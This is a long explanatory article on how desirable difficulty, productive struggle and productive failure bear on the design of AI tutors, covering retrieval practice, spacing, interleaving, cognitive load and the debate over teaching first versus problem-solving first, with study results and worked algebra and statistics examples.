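# Productive struggle and desirable difficulty in the design of AI tutoring systems

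## Learning, performance and the job of a tutor

An AI tutoring system is a program that teaches by conversation. A student types a question or an attempted answer, and a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to write text, composes a reply. The model can explain a mistake, but it can also do the whole exercise, and research on memory and classroom teaching suggests that students learn from some of the effort this would spare them. Designers therefore have to decide when the tutor should help and how much it should tell the student.

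A fourteen-year-old is solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. She writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and gets x = 9, which the exercise page marks wrong, so she asks an AI for help. The AI could give her a full solution, explaining that the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 and x = 17. Or it could ask her what the 3 multiplies. She might copy the solution in ten seconds, whereas with the question she might spend four minutes and get another wrong answer before she reaches 17.

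The full solution looks better on the exercise page because it gets her to the right answer sooner and with fewer errors. But a week later she takes a quiz without the AI, and one of the problems is 5(x − 2) = 3x + 8. If she still multiplies only the first term in the brackets, she will get 5 instead of 9. *Performance* is how well a student does during practice, with whatever help is available. *Learning* is a lasting change in what she can do alone, and it shows only on a later test without help. Neither this example nor her practice score can establish which reply teaches more. She might study the solution line by line and remember it, and the question might only annoy her.

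Psychologists came to distinguish learning from performance through experiments in which performance did not reflect learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) describes a 1930 study in which Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that found food at the end from the first day soon made few errors. Rats that found none until day 11 made as many errors as rats that never found any, then improved almost at once to the level of the first group. They had been learning the maze before their behaviour showed it. In a later experiment, people practised climbing a ladder, some with plenty of rest and some with little. The group with little rest climbed fewer rungs during training but caught up on a delayed test, so the gap an instructor would have seen during training was mostly due to fatigue.

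One theory of why this happens is that every memory has two strengths. Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, call them storage strength, which is how well a person has learned something and connected it to other knowledge, and retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now. Performance depends on retrieval strength. Practice adds to storage strength, but it adds less when retrieval strength is already high. If the theory is right, a student who has just read that the 3 multiplies both terms will solve the next equation of the same kind easily but gain little from it. The student would gain more from solving it later, after some forgetting.

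### Desirable difficulty, productive struggle, productive failure

Robert Bjork coined the term *desirable difficulty* in 1994 for a condition of practice that lowers performance now and raises learning later. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) give examples such as spreading study sessions out, mixing topics, varying the setting and using tests as a way to study. They also argue that a learner who looks up an answer she could have worked out from what she knows loses a chance to learn. But a difficulty is desirable, they argue, only if the learner has the background to respond to it successfully, and this condition matters a great deal for tutors. "Many difficulties are undesirable during instruction and forever after," they write. The question about the bracket may be a desirable difficulty for a student who learned the rule last month and has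 half forgotten it, but it is an obstacle for a student who never learned the rule.

*Productive struggle* is a term from research on mathematics teaching. It means effort on a problem the student cannot yet solve easily, from which the student learns. Many researchers use the 2007 definition by James Hiebert and Douglas Grouws. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Something fun for a change*, they exclude needless frustration, overly difficult problems and the despair of students to whom little of the material makes sense. *Productive struggle in middle school mathematics classrooms* (Warshauer, 2014) applied the idea to 186 episodes in the classes of six Texas teachers and examined whether each teacher's response preserved the thinking the task required. Earlier classroom studies had found several ways that teachers remove this thinking. A teacher can state the answer, turn the problem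 into mechanical steps, or ask a series of questions so narrow that only the answer is left to say. An AI that asks the algebra student "what is 3 times 4?" has already done the hard part of the problem for her.

*A Systematic Review of Productive Struggle Definitions* (Kamlue, 2026) examined 39 publications and found limited consensus on what the term means. Kamlue also studied 26 future elementary teachers as they discussed how to compare two fractions. Most of their justifications showed better understanding afterwards, whether or not the person had struggled, so struggle was not the only way this group learned. Because the definition of productive struggle includes the outcome, an observer can apply it confidently only once the outcome is known. A tutor has to act earlier, when productive and unproductive struggle still look much the same.

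*Productive failure* is a lesson design with two phases, described in Kapur and Roll's *Productive Failure* (2023). Students first try to solve a new kind of problem that calls for a concept they have not met. The teacher then compares their attempts and teaches the standard method. In the main example, ninth-graders invent a formula to determine which of three footballers scores most consistently before the teacher introduces the standard deviation. "Failure" means only that students typically do not find the standard solution by themselves. The problem must also allow several approaches and let students judge for themselves how well each one works, so giving them a hard problem before a lecture is not enough.

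Desirable difficulty, productive struggle and productive failure are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Desirable difficulty concerns the conditions of practice, such as whether the next bracket equation comes straight after the first or on Thursday among other kinds of problems. Productive struggle is a state of the learner, such as the student trying to see why 9 doesn't work when she puts it back into the equation. Productive failure is a plan for a lesson, which a textbook author can write without a student present. Each can occur without the others. A student may solve a well-spaced problem at once, without struggling, and a student in a carefully planned productive-failure lesson may give up after a minute.

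### What an AI tutor consists of

An AI tutor is built around a language model, usually a general-purpose one made by an AI company. The designers add written instructions, which are sent to the model along with the student's messages and specify, among other things, whether it may state an answer. They may also supply course material, such as the problem, a worked solution and a list of common errors. The tutor also includes the page where the student works, which determines whether the tutor can see her attempt, whether the chat opens automatically and whether she can skip it.

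These choices can turn the same model into quite different products. An *answering chatbot* gives solutions when a student asks for them. A *guided tutor* is instructed or trained to offer questions and hints before answers or instead of them. Khanmigo was one of the first guided tutors in American schools. The education non-profit Khan Academy launched it in 2023 after getting early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe the version they studied in Tennessee, which withheld answers and responded with hints and questions about the problem on the screen. For most of the two-year trial, students had to click to open it. In January 2026, Khan Academy set it to open by default shortly after the page loaded. Whether the tutor opens by default is a separate design choice from how it answers.

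Tutoring software is decades older than language models. *Cognitive Tutors*, a well-known family of such programs, guide students through the individual steps of a problem. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* explains that they also estimate statistically which small skills each student has mastered, and use this to choose the next problem until the student has mastered them all. The main limit of this generation of software was its feedback. People wrote the hints in advance, so a program could mark a step wrong and display the matching hint, but it could not discuss with the student why she had taken that step, as a language model can. An advantage of prewritten hints was that people could decide beforehand how much each one would reveal. A language model determines this anew in every message, and a student can press it to reveal more.

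### How a trial measures learning

Researchers run randomized trials to find out whether a tutor produces learning. They choose at random which students get the tutor, and later give everyone the same test. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, so if their scores differ by more than chance can explain, the tutor probably caused the difference.

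Tests use different scales, so researchers divide the difference in average scores by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores among students. Suppose 100 students with a tutor average 64 points and 100 without one average 60, and the SD is 16. Then

effect = (64 − 60) / 16 = 0.25 SD.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the tutor scores at about the 60th percentile of the group without it. The same four points would be 0.5 SD on a test with an SD of 8, so an effect measured in SD depends on who takes the test as well as on how much they learned. In a trial of this size, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about −0.03 to 0.53 SD. That range includes zero, so the trial could not rule out that the tutor had no effect.

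### How much human tutoring helps

The most famous number in the field comes from "The 2 Sigma Problem", a 1984 essay in which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations (sigmas), enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to the 98th. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, called a 2023 talk promoting Khanmigo "The Two Sigma Solution".

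Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* traces the claim to the dissertations of two of Bloom's students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Both ran small, three-week randomized experiments and found effects of about two SD. But their tutored students also took extra quizzes, and anyone who scored below 80 or 90 percent got corrections and a second quiz. By Burke's account, the tutored students also spent about an hour more per week on instruction. A third group had the quizzes and corrections without a tutor and gained about 1.1 SD, which leaves roughly 0.9 for the tutoring itself. The tests covered only the topic of those three weeks, which the researchers had picked because it was new to the students. A 1982 review of tutoring studies found an average effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests that researchers wrote themselves and 0.27 on broad standardized ones.

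In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn revised the estimate. His averages, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* presents them, were 0.79 SD for human tutors, 0.76 for software that responds to each step of a student's work and 0.31 for software that responds only to the final answer. These come from different experiments, so small gaps between them mean little. The large gap between the two kinds of software suggests that much of a tutor's value lies in responding to the student's intermediate steps, which good software could already do before students could chat with it.

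Randomized evaluations of tutoring programmes in schools have found even smaller effects. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024), in *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, pooled 89 trials and found an average effect of 0.29 SD, or 0.27 in mathematics, which is still large for education. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019) examined 141 large trials of many kinds of school programmes in Britain and the United States and found a mean effect of 0.06 SD. Mathematics practice software without a language model has generally produced effects between 0.05 and 0.20 SD, according to Oreopoulos and Low.

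Even 0.3 SD may be too much to expect of a product meant for whole school systems. In *What impacts should we expect from tutoring at scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken gathered 265 trials and found that effects on standardized tests in large American programmes were a third to a half as large as the overall average. A recent study of tutoring for more than 17,000 students in several districts found effects of 0.06 to 0.09 SD, as THE Journal reported in *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025). Part of the decline comes from lower attendance. Loeb and Robinson point out in *Tutoring* that trials mostly measure the effect of offering tutoring, and that nearly everyone offered it in the small early programmes took it up. An AI tutor that raised standardized scores by 0.1 SD across a district would therefore be doing about as well as human tutors do at that scale,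 though it would fall far short of Bloom's figure.

### Which effort to keep

A designer can't tell from these averages what the tutor should do when the algebra student asks for help. Brcic and Frljic (2026), in *The Effortless Trap*, offer the rule of thumb that if AI makes a learning task feel effortless, it is in the wrong place. They add that effort has no value for its own sake. Busywork is tiring and teaches nothing, and AI can usefully look things up and handle formatting as long as the student still practises the skill she is there to build.

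The same step can be useful practice for one student and busywork for another. A student who is learning to solve equations needs to practise expanding the bracket. For an older student who meets the same equation halfway through a physics problem, expanding the bracket may be a chore, and a tutor that did it for him would free his attention for the physics. A beginner who has never seen a bracket expanded may only get frustrated by trying, even though she is supposed to learn that skill. The central question in a tutor's design is which effort to preserve and which to remove. To decide this, the tutor needs to know what the exercise is for and what the student can already do.

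## Practice that is harder now and remembered longer

A student can make her practice harder without changing what she studies. She can close the book and try to recall the material, wait a few days before returning to it, mix different kinds of problems, or try to answer a question before seeing the solution. These four techniques are the standard examples of desirable difficulties.

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's explanation starts from the distinction between storage strength, which is how well something has been learned, and retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now. Bjork and Bjork (2023) illustrate the two with addresses and names in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*. The address of a house where someone has lived for years is high in both. The address of a shop she first visited this morning has high retrieval strength today but little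 storage strength, because she has barely learned it. She once knew the name of her best friend from primary school thoroughly, so its storage strength is high, but she may now struggle to recall it.

In the theory, retrieval strength falls as time passes and as the surroundings and other reminders change, but storage strength never falls, so forgetting is a loss of access to a memory that is still there. Recalling something adds more to both strengths than rereading it does. Both kinds of practice add more retrieval strength when storage strength is high, but less storage strength when retrieval strength is high.

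That is why some forgetting can help the algebra student, up to a point. If she learns the rule about the bracket on Monday and needs half a minute to recall it on Thursday, she will probably forget it more slowly afterwards. If she has forgotten it completely by Thursday, she has to look it up instead.

Researchers can't measure the two strengths directly, so they test the theory's predictions, such as that harder recall should help more. In *Semantic relatedness and the efficacy of retrieval practice*, Gupta, Pan and Rickard (2026) had people practise word pairs and tested them a day later. Recall with feedback beat rereading for all the pairs, but its advantage was 26% smaller when the two words were close in meaning, presumably because the first word then made the second easy to recall. However, *Feedback at Test Can Reverse the Retrieval-Effort Effect* reports that feedback at the time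 of the test can reverse the advantage of harder recall. *A Special Issue Introduction* gives a simpler explanation than the theory's, that people think about material more deeply when they have to answer a question about it or have begun to forget it. Both explanations lead to much the same advice for tutor designers.

### Recalling instead of rereading

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 120 university students two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students read each passage for seven minutes. They then reread one passage for another seven minutes and wrote down everything they could remember of the other, without finding out what they had missed. Students tested five minutes later recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had practised recalling. Students tested a week later recalled 42% of the reread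 passage and 56% of the other.

The contrast was larger in a second experiment. One group read a passage in four separate periods, getting through it about 14 times. Another group read it about three times in the first period and spent the other three periods trying to recall it. After five minutes the rereaders scored higher, with 83% against 71%, but after a week they scored lower, with 40% against 61%. The rereaders had been more confident that they would remember the passage. The final test asked for the same kind of writing that the recall group had practised, so familiarity with the task may account for some of the difference.

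Effects in schools are smaller and vary a lot. *Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026) combined 59 studies of practice tests in primary and secondary schools. Taking practice tests, rather than none, had an average effect of 0.22 SD when researchers compared separate groups of students, and 0.46 SD when they compared the same students' results on material with and without practice tests.

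The evidence is weakest in mathematics, the subject of many AI tutors. Murray, Horner and Göbel (2025), in *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice*, found only seven studies that compared testing with restudying in mathematics. The average effect was 0.18 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.44, so the true effect may be zero. It isn't obvious what rereading would mean in mathematics. Lisa Fazio compared recalling how to multiply fractions with following a worked example (a problem with its full solution written out). The worked examples led to better results on an immediate test, but recall led to better retention on a delayed one.

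### Leaving time between sessions

Spacing means spreading the same amount of study over several sessions, whereas massed practice puts it all in one. Psychologists have studied spacing since the nineteenth century, but only about a dozen of the more than 400 reports in one earlier review tested people a day or more after their last session. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, therefore ran a much longer experiment over the internet. They taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as that Norway eats the most spicy Mexican food of any European nation. Participants studied until they had answered every question correctly once, then returned for a single review 0 to 105 days later. In the review, they answered every question twice and saw the correct answer each time. They took the final test 7 to 350 days after the review.

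For every delay, recall first rose as the gap grew and then declined. The best gap depended on how long people had to remember the facts:

| Days from review to final test | Best gap among those tried | Best gap estimated from the curve | Gain in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 day | 3 days | 10% |
| 35 | 11 days | 8 days | 59% |
| 70 | 21 days | 12 days | 111% |
| 350 | 21 days | 27 days | 77% |

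Everyone had the same number of review questions, so extra practice in the review can't explain the gains. However, the study measured these gains only on isolated trivia and among people who stayed to the end. Designers can still use the finding that the best gap between study and review grows with the time until the test but becomes a smaller fraction of it. Waiting too long is also safer than not waiting long enough. In a smaller laboratory study by the same group, with a test six months after the review, a one-month gap was best, shorter gaps were much worse, and longer ones were only slightly worse.

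Classroom studies support spacing too. In *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, Mawson and Kang (2025) combined 22 reports covering more than 3,000 students and found an average advantage of 0.54 SD over massed practice. For mathematics, Murray and colleagues found an advantage of 0.28 SD across 27 studies (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.38). The effect was 0.43 when researchers taught a skill on its own and 0.24 when they spaced the practice within a real course. The lower figure is the better guide for a tutor that accompanies a course.

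### Mixing kinds of problems

Most mathematics textbooks follow a lesson with problems that all use the method just taught. Researchers call this order *blocked*. In an *interleaved* order, the next problem usually needs a different method. The following three kinds of problem look alike but need different operations. The first two are adapted from Rohrer and Hartwig's *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2023).

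| Kind | Problem | Operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jo ran ¼ km and Mo ran ½ km farther. How far did Mo run? | Add | ¾ km |
| B | Jo ran ¼ km and Mo ran half as far. How far did Mo run? | Multiply | ⅛ km |
| C | Jo ran ¼ km, which was half as far as Mo ran. How far did Mo run? | Divide | ½ km |

A student gets twelve problems, four of each kind with different numbers. She might get them in either of these orders:

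- Blocked: A A A A B B B B C C C C
- Interleaved: A B C B A C A C B C B A

A student might be able to add, multiply and divide fractions but not know which operation a word problem calls for. She would add on the first problem because the lesson was about addition. After each attempt she would see the correct solution, and she would use the same operation on the next problem. If the 12 problems were grouped by operation (blocked), she would miss only problems 5 and 9, where the operation changes, and score 10 out of 12. If they were interleaved so that the operation changed every time, she would get only the first problem right.

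The student's knowledge is the same in both orders. In the blocked order, she can score well without reading the stories, because she only needs to find the two fractions and repeat the same operation. In the interleaved order, she has to choose an operation twelve times, and each correction shows her a choice she got wrong. She also returns to each kind of problem after a break, though on a single worksheet the break lasts only minutes. Software that moved students on after three correct answers in a row would pass her at problem 3 of the blocked order, before she had needed to choose an operation.

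In the main classroom trial, Rohrer and colleagues randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes in Florida, with 787 students, to mostly blocked or mostly interleaved worksheets for about four months. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, funded the work and explains in *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2016) that the worksheets differed only in the order of their problems. Both groups then did the same interleaved review. On an unannounced test a month later, the interleaved classes averaged 61% and the blocked classes 38%, a difference of 0.83 SD. The What Works Clearinghouse, which assesses education research for the US government, found in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020) that the trial met its standards without reservations.

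An effect of 0.83 SD is very large for a change that costs nothing, and later evidence suggests that most schools should expect less. The researchers wrote the test, and all the classes came from one district. A larger replication is under way on ASSISTments, an online platform for mathematics exercises. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* gives preliminary results for 813 students in eight districts. The interleaved classes scored 0.18 SD higher than the other classes on a test four weeks later, a difference just short of statistical significance. A 2019 meta-analysis cited by Murray and colleagues put the average effect of interleaving in mathematics at 0.34 SD. None of these figures isolates the effect of practice in choosing a method, because mixing problems also spaces them out.

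### Producing an answer before seeing it

*Generation* means working out an answer from a clue and what one already knows, instead of reading it. Unlike self-testing, it doesn't require having studied the answer first. In 1978 the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed people pairs of words linked by a rule, such as having the same meaning. Some people read the whole pair, for example "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to supply the second word, and they later remembered the words better. In 2007 Sharon Bertsch and colleagues combined 86 studies of the effect and found an average advantage of 0.40 SD.

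The clues in such experiments are usually easy, so nearly everyone succeeds. A tutor could do something similar by showing a worked solution one line at a time and asking for the next line before revealing it. Bjork and Bjork argue that even a failed attempt may help a learner take in the answer if it brings some of the relevant knowledge to mind. Some lessons take this idea much further by having students attempt whole problems before anyone teaches them the method.

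### When the difficulty stops helping

A student who lacks the knowledge to succeed gains little from any of these techniques. The undergraduates who practised recalling a passage could write down about 70% of it on their first attempt. Someone who had understood only a tenth of it would have had very little to practise. Rohrer and Hartwig expect weaker students to need more blocked problems before mixed ones, and they think some blocking may help anyone new to a skill. In the running example, a student who can't yet multiply fractions should probably do several B problems in a row first, since she can't practise choosing among operations she can't carry out.

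Difficulty may also stop helping when a student must hold many parts of the material in mind together. This objection comes from the psychologist John Sweller's *cognitive load theory*, which starts from the limits of working memory: a person can hold and use only a small amount of information at one time. *Element interactivity* is the degree to which the parts of a task depend on one another, so that a student has to think about them together. Learning a list of foreign words has low element interactivity because a student can learn each word separately. Solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 has high element interactivity for a beginner, who must keep track of the bracket, the minus sign, the two sides and the goal. It is lower for an experienced student, who expands the bracket without thinking about it.

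In 2015 Tamara van Gog and Sweller used this idea to argue that the benefit of testing shrinks, or even disappears, as material becomes more complex. Dietrichson and colleagues explain that to learn a complex procedure, a student has to connect its parts into a single method. She may do this more easily while studying a worked example than while trying to remember the next step, because remembering takes up the working memory she needs to see how the parts fit. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* extends the argument to generation. If the argument is right, techniques that work for vocabulary could fail for much of what students ask AI tutors about.

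Jeffrey Karpicke and William Aue replied the same year. They objected that van Gog and Sweller had no way to measure element interactivity and so had applied the idea inconsistently. They also cited experiments in which recall did help with complex texts, and argued that poor recall tasks, such as having students recall everything immediately, caused some of the failures. More recently, *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* listed benefits for complicated subjects such as physiology and how cells produce energy. Yang (2021) found that classroom quizzes helped students understand concepts and apply knowledge as well as remember facts.

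The dispute isn't settled, but the claim that testing fails whenever material is complex looks too strong. In exploratory analyses, Dietrichson and colleagues found that practice tests seemed less effective with complex material, as van Gog and Sweller would expect. Interleaving may have a similar limit. Hendrick (2026), in *The Monthly Dispatch*, describes a study of 376 upper secondary students learning complex physics in which interleaving alone did not help. But Fazio's result with fractions shows that worked examples can do better on an immediate test and worse on a later one, so studies that test students straight away can't settle the dispute.

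Both positions allow the practice to change as the student improves. A beginner could study worked examples until the separate steps become routine. Recalling the method would then strain her working memory less, and she could practise it from memory, mixed with other kinds of problems. A tutor therefore has to set difficulty by the student's record with the particular skill, for which her age or school year is a poor substitute.

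### What scheduling can do

Spacing and interleaving change the order and timing of problems, so a tutor can use both without withholding answers. Participants in Cepeda's experiment saw the correct answer after every review question. Rohrer and Hartwig recommend showing students the solution to every problem soon after they attempt it. They consider this especially important in mixed practice, because students fail more often there and can't learn from a failure without seeing the solution.

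Software could personalise review well before language models. Lindsey (2014) compared three ways of choosing review material in a middle-school Spanish course. The first covered only the current chapter, the second also brought back an earlier chapter after a fixed interval, and the third matched reviews to each student's record. Personalised review improved course retention by 16.5% over reviewing only the current chapter, and by 10% over the fixed interval.

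Scheduling alone is not enough for self-testing and generation, because the student has to attempt an answer before she sees it. The tutor can prompt this attempt. Brcic and Frljic suggest, for instance, that AI could write a short recall quiz to open a lesson. The tutor has to withhold the answer at least until the student has tried, but it can give the full answer immediately afterwards. If a chatbot that gives answers is open beside the quiz, she can get the answer first, and then she is only reading.

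A tutor that only answers questions can't schedule practice, because the student's homework determines which problems she brings. Rohrer and Hartwig found that in six widely used American seventh-grade textbooks, between 55% and 86% of the practice problems could be solved with the same strategy as the problem before. To change that order, designers need to control the exercises as well as the conversation, and to record what each student practised and when. For an exam ten weeks after the review, Cepeda's results suggest reviewing a topic roughly two or three weeks after the student first learns it. The language model can then write a new problem of the same kind, so that she has to recall the method rather than the previous answer.

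## Trying a problem before being taught

Manu Kapur, the learning scientist who developed productive failure, has often tested the design with a problem about three footballers that leads students towards the standard deviation.

### A lesson on consistency

In one problem, a football club wants to hire the most consistent of three strikers. Students get a table of the goals that Mike Arwen, Dave Backhand and Ivan Right scored in each of 20 seasons, and have to invent a formula for consistency. All three players average 14 goals a season, with 9 in their worst season and 19 in their best. Kapur and Roll explain that the averages and ranges match on purpose. Students who try these familiar measures soon have to look at how the goals are distributed.

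Kapur (2015), in *Learning from Productive Failure*, describes a version that takes four 50-minute periods. For the first two, students work on the problem in groups of three, and the teacher gives no hints about the mathematics. In similar classes, groups invented about seven methods on average, which Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011), in *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, sort into averages, graphs, counts and differences. This is what some of them give for the three strikers, with the standard deviation in the last row:

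| Method | Arwen | Backhand | Right | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average goals per season | 14 | 14 | 14 | Ignores the spread |
| Best season minus worst | 10 | 10 | 10 | Uses only two seasons |
| Number of seasons with exactly 14 goals | 4 | 6 | 2 | Treats 13 goals and 9 goals alike |
| Sum of yearly changes, with falls as negative | 0 | 2 | 5 | Rises and falls cancel |
| Sum of yearly changes, ignoring signs | 84 | 54 | 91 | Depends on the order of the seasons |
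| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 | |

A group that adds up the yearly changes with their signs gets 0 for Arwen, as if he had scored the same number every year. But his total rose or fell by four or five goals each time, so the students can see for themselves that something is wrong. Ignoring the signs fixes this, but the sum still depends on the order of the totals, which is harder to notice. If Arwen had scored the same 20 totals in ascending order, his sum would be 10 instead of 84.

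In the third period, the teacher compares the groups' methods and then works through the standard one, which is to subtract the player's average from his goals in each season, square the results, average the squares and take the square root. Backhand's squares add up to 114, so his standard deviation is √(114 / 20), or about 2.4, the lowest of the three. Several of these steps fix faults in the students' own methods. Measuring from the average makes the order of the seasons irrelevant, and squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling. In the fourth period, the students solve three more problems and the teacher discusses the solutions. None of the groups in these studies had found the standard deviation on their own.

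### Why a failed attempt might help

Kapur's explanation is that inventing a formula makes students recall what they already know about averages, graphs and differences, and shows them what each can and can't do. When a formula fails, they discover what they are missing. Comparing their attempts with the standard method then draws their attention to the features that matter. A student who learns the formula first can apply it correctly without wondering why it squares the differences.

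Kapur found that students who generated more methods learned more from the lesson. That fits the explanation, but more capable or interested students might both generate more methods and learn more. Experiments that replace one part of the lesson are more informative. In one by Kapur and Bielaczyc, 31 ninth-grade boys invented methods while 23 others studied and ranked seven methods from earlier students, which the researchers had rewritten as clear worked examples. Both classes then had the same teaching. On questions about the concept, the inventors averaged 4.8 out of 10 and the others 3.4. There was no real difference between the groups in calculating the standard deviation.

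In another experiment, the teacher of the comparison class explained ten important features of the standard deviation, including why the differences must be positive. The class that had invented methods first still did better on conceptual questions, but no longer did better on other kinds. Both experiments compared just two classes, which may have differed from the start. Kapur reports that a later experiment, published in 2014, assigned individual students at random and had them work alone. On conceptual understanding and transfer, students who invented methods first did best, those who first judged other students' failed methods came second, and those who were taught first came last.

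The evidence is less clear on whether students should get hints while they are inventing. In a 2011 study of 109 seventh-graders, Kapur found that a class without hints learned more than a class with them, but each condition had only one class. Katharina Loibl and Nikol Rummel later found that hints led to better inventions without changing how much students learned. Mathematical hints from an AI tutor may therefore add little to learning in this phase, though the tutor could still encourage students to keep trying.

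### What the studies found

The first experiment, which Kapur published in full in 2008, had no teaching phase. Kapur's 2006 conference paper on the study describes 309 eleventh-grade science students in India who worked in groups of three, over text chat, on physics problems about car accidents. Some groups, chosen at random, got loosely defined problems, and the others got the same problems in a more structured form. The groups with loosely defined problems had more chaotic discussions and produced worse solutions. Afterwards every student worked alone, first on structured problems and then on loosely defined ones, and the students from those groups did better on both. This suggests that a failed attempt can prepare students to learn from later problems, not only from a teacher.

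Later studies compared the two-phase lesson with ordinary teaching. In Kapur and Bielaczyc's first experiment, one class of ninth-grade boys spent two periods on the strikers problem, then two periods being taught. The other class had four periods of explanation, worked problems and practice, with homework. Both classes averaged 8.7 out of 10 on calculating a standard deviation. On conceptual questions, the class that had tried the problem first averaged 6.1, compared with 3.0 for the other class, even though it had solved fewer practice problems and had no homework.

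In a 2021 meta-analysis, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 166 comparisons between lessons that began with a problem and lessons that began with teaching, covering more than 12,000 participants. Kapur and Roll report that starting with the problem had an average advantage of 0.36 SD (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) in conceptual understanding and transfer. The average difference in carrying out procedures was close to zero. Kapur and Roll therefore recommend starting with a problem for three to five big ideas a semester, and they list manipulating algebraic variables among the skills it doesn't teach better than ordinary instruction. If the algebra student only needs to become fluent at expanding brackets, a tutor has no reason to start with a problem.

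Students from secondary school upwards benefited from trying the problem first, but second- to fifth-graders did slightly better on average when taught first. Kapur and Roll suggest that older students are better at judging their own solutions, and add that the studies with young children tended to follow the design less closely. Teaching first also worked better for general skills such as designing a fair experiment. A badly designed experiment still produces a result, so a student may never notice that she has failed.

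The advantage rose to as much as 0.58 SD in studies that followed Kapur's design closely, for example by having the teacher build on students' own attempts. This figure needs some caution because the lessons closest to his design were mostly tested in weaker studies. The randomized experiments, which changed only the order of the two phases, had on average about a third of the design's features. Comparisons of whole classes had about three-quarters, but their groups could also differ in other ways, such as who taught them. The two types of study did not differ significantly in their average effects.

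### The case for teaching first

Many researchers think students should see the method before they try to use it. The best-known statement of this view is Kirschner, Sweller and Clark's *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006). They argue from cognitive load theory that a beginner's search for a formula takes up the working memory she needs for learning, whereas a worked example gives her the method directly. In a passage that Kapur quotes, they conclude that with new material "learners should be explicitly shown what to do and how to do it."

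Kapur replies that most of the studies behind this conclusion compared teaching with discovery that was never followed by teaching. They show that students need an explanation, but not that it has to come first. In *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019) accept that the evidence on order is much less clear, and they ran two randomized experiments to test whether the order matters.

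The students were about ten years old and had to find the most efficient of several light bulbs. Suppose bulb A uses 30 joules of electricity per second and gives out 15 as light, B uses 20 and gives out 12, and C uses 30 and gives out 12. Many children choose A because it gives the most light. But B is the most efficient, since 12 / 20 is 60%, compared with 50% for A and 40% for C. The researchers counted eight elements that a beginner has to think about together in such a problem. They counted twelve in the second experiment, where the children first had to work out the light energy from the heat.

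One group spent 15 minutes on these problems while the other read about an unrelated topic. Both groups then attended the same 25-minute lesson, and afterwards they swapped tasks, so only the order differed. The children who had the lesson first scored higher on every test:

| Experiment and test | Lesson first | Problems first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (64 students, six days later): similar problems | 24.7 of 35 | 17.6 of 35 | 0.56 SD |
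| 1: transfer | 11.4 of 28 | 8.3 of 28 | 0.47 SD, not significant |
| 2 (71 students, next day): similar problems | 31.1 of 48 | 21.4 of 48 | 0.57 SD |
| 2: transfer | 15.2 of 27 | 10.2 of 27 | 0.56 SD |

These are large differences from well-controlled experiments, but a supporter of productive failure could still object. The children were at an age where the meta-analysis found no benefit, and most of the marks were for correct calculations. The teacher discussed prepared examples of common mistakes instead of building on what the children had just tried. Ashman and colleagues answer that their problems met the main requirements because the problems used everyday language and allowed several methods. The objection is fair here, but if supporters decided only afterwards which lessons counted as productive failure, they could use it to dismiss any bad result.

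### What the two sides dispute

Both sides agree that a teacher should explain the standard method and that a student's existing knowledge determines how much she can handle. They disagree about who counts as a novice. Researchers on one side tend to treat students as novices until they know the correct method. Kapur, on the other side, argues that students who have never heard of the standard deviation still know about averages and have an intuitive idea of consistency, so the problem is only partly new to them. He reports that in three Singapore schools with very different results in mathematics, students differed less than one might expect in how many methods they could invent, and trying the problem first worked better in all three.

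Researchers also dispute whether the better order depends on the complexity of the material. Ashman and colleagues suggest that teaching should come first when many elements interact, and that starting with a problem may help when few do. They think this could explain why productive failure improves scores on conceptual questions, some of which ask for little more than a definition. *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first* (Chen and Kalyuga, 2020) also lists complexity as a possible reason for the conflicting results. But Ashman and colleagues tested only complex material, so their experiments can't show whether the better order reverses for simple material. The standard deviation, a common topic in productive failure studies, doesn't look simple either. And as in the dispute over practice tests, researchers can use element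 interactivity to explain almost any result unless they estimate it beforehand.

The results also depend heavily on what the comparison group did. In Kapur's 2014 experiment, students in the comparison group learned the standard method and then spent a long time solving one problem in several ways. This matched the other group's task, but Ashman and colleagues doubt that any teacher would choose such a lesson. They prefer experiments that swap the order of a worked example and a practice problem, and in all the ones they cite, showing the example first worked better. The weakness of those experiments is that their problem-first lessons leave out the comparison of students' own methods, which Kapur considers essential.

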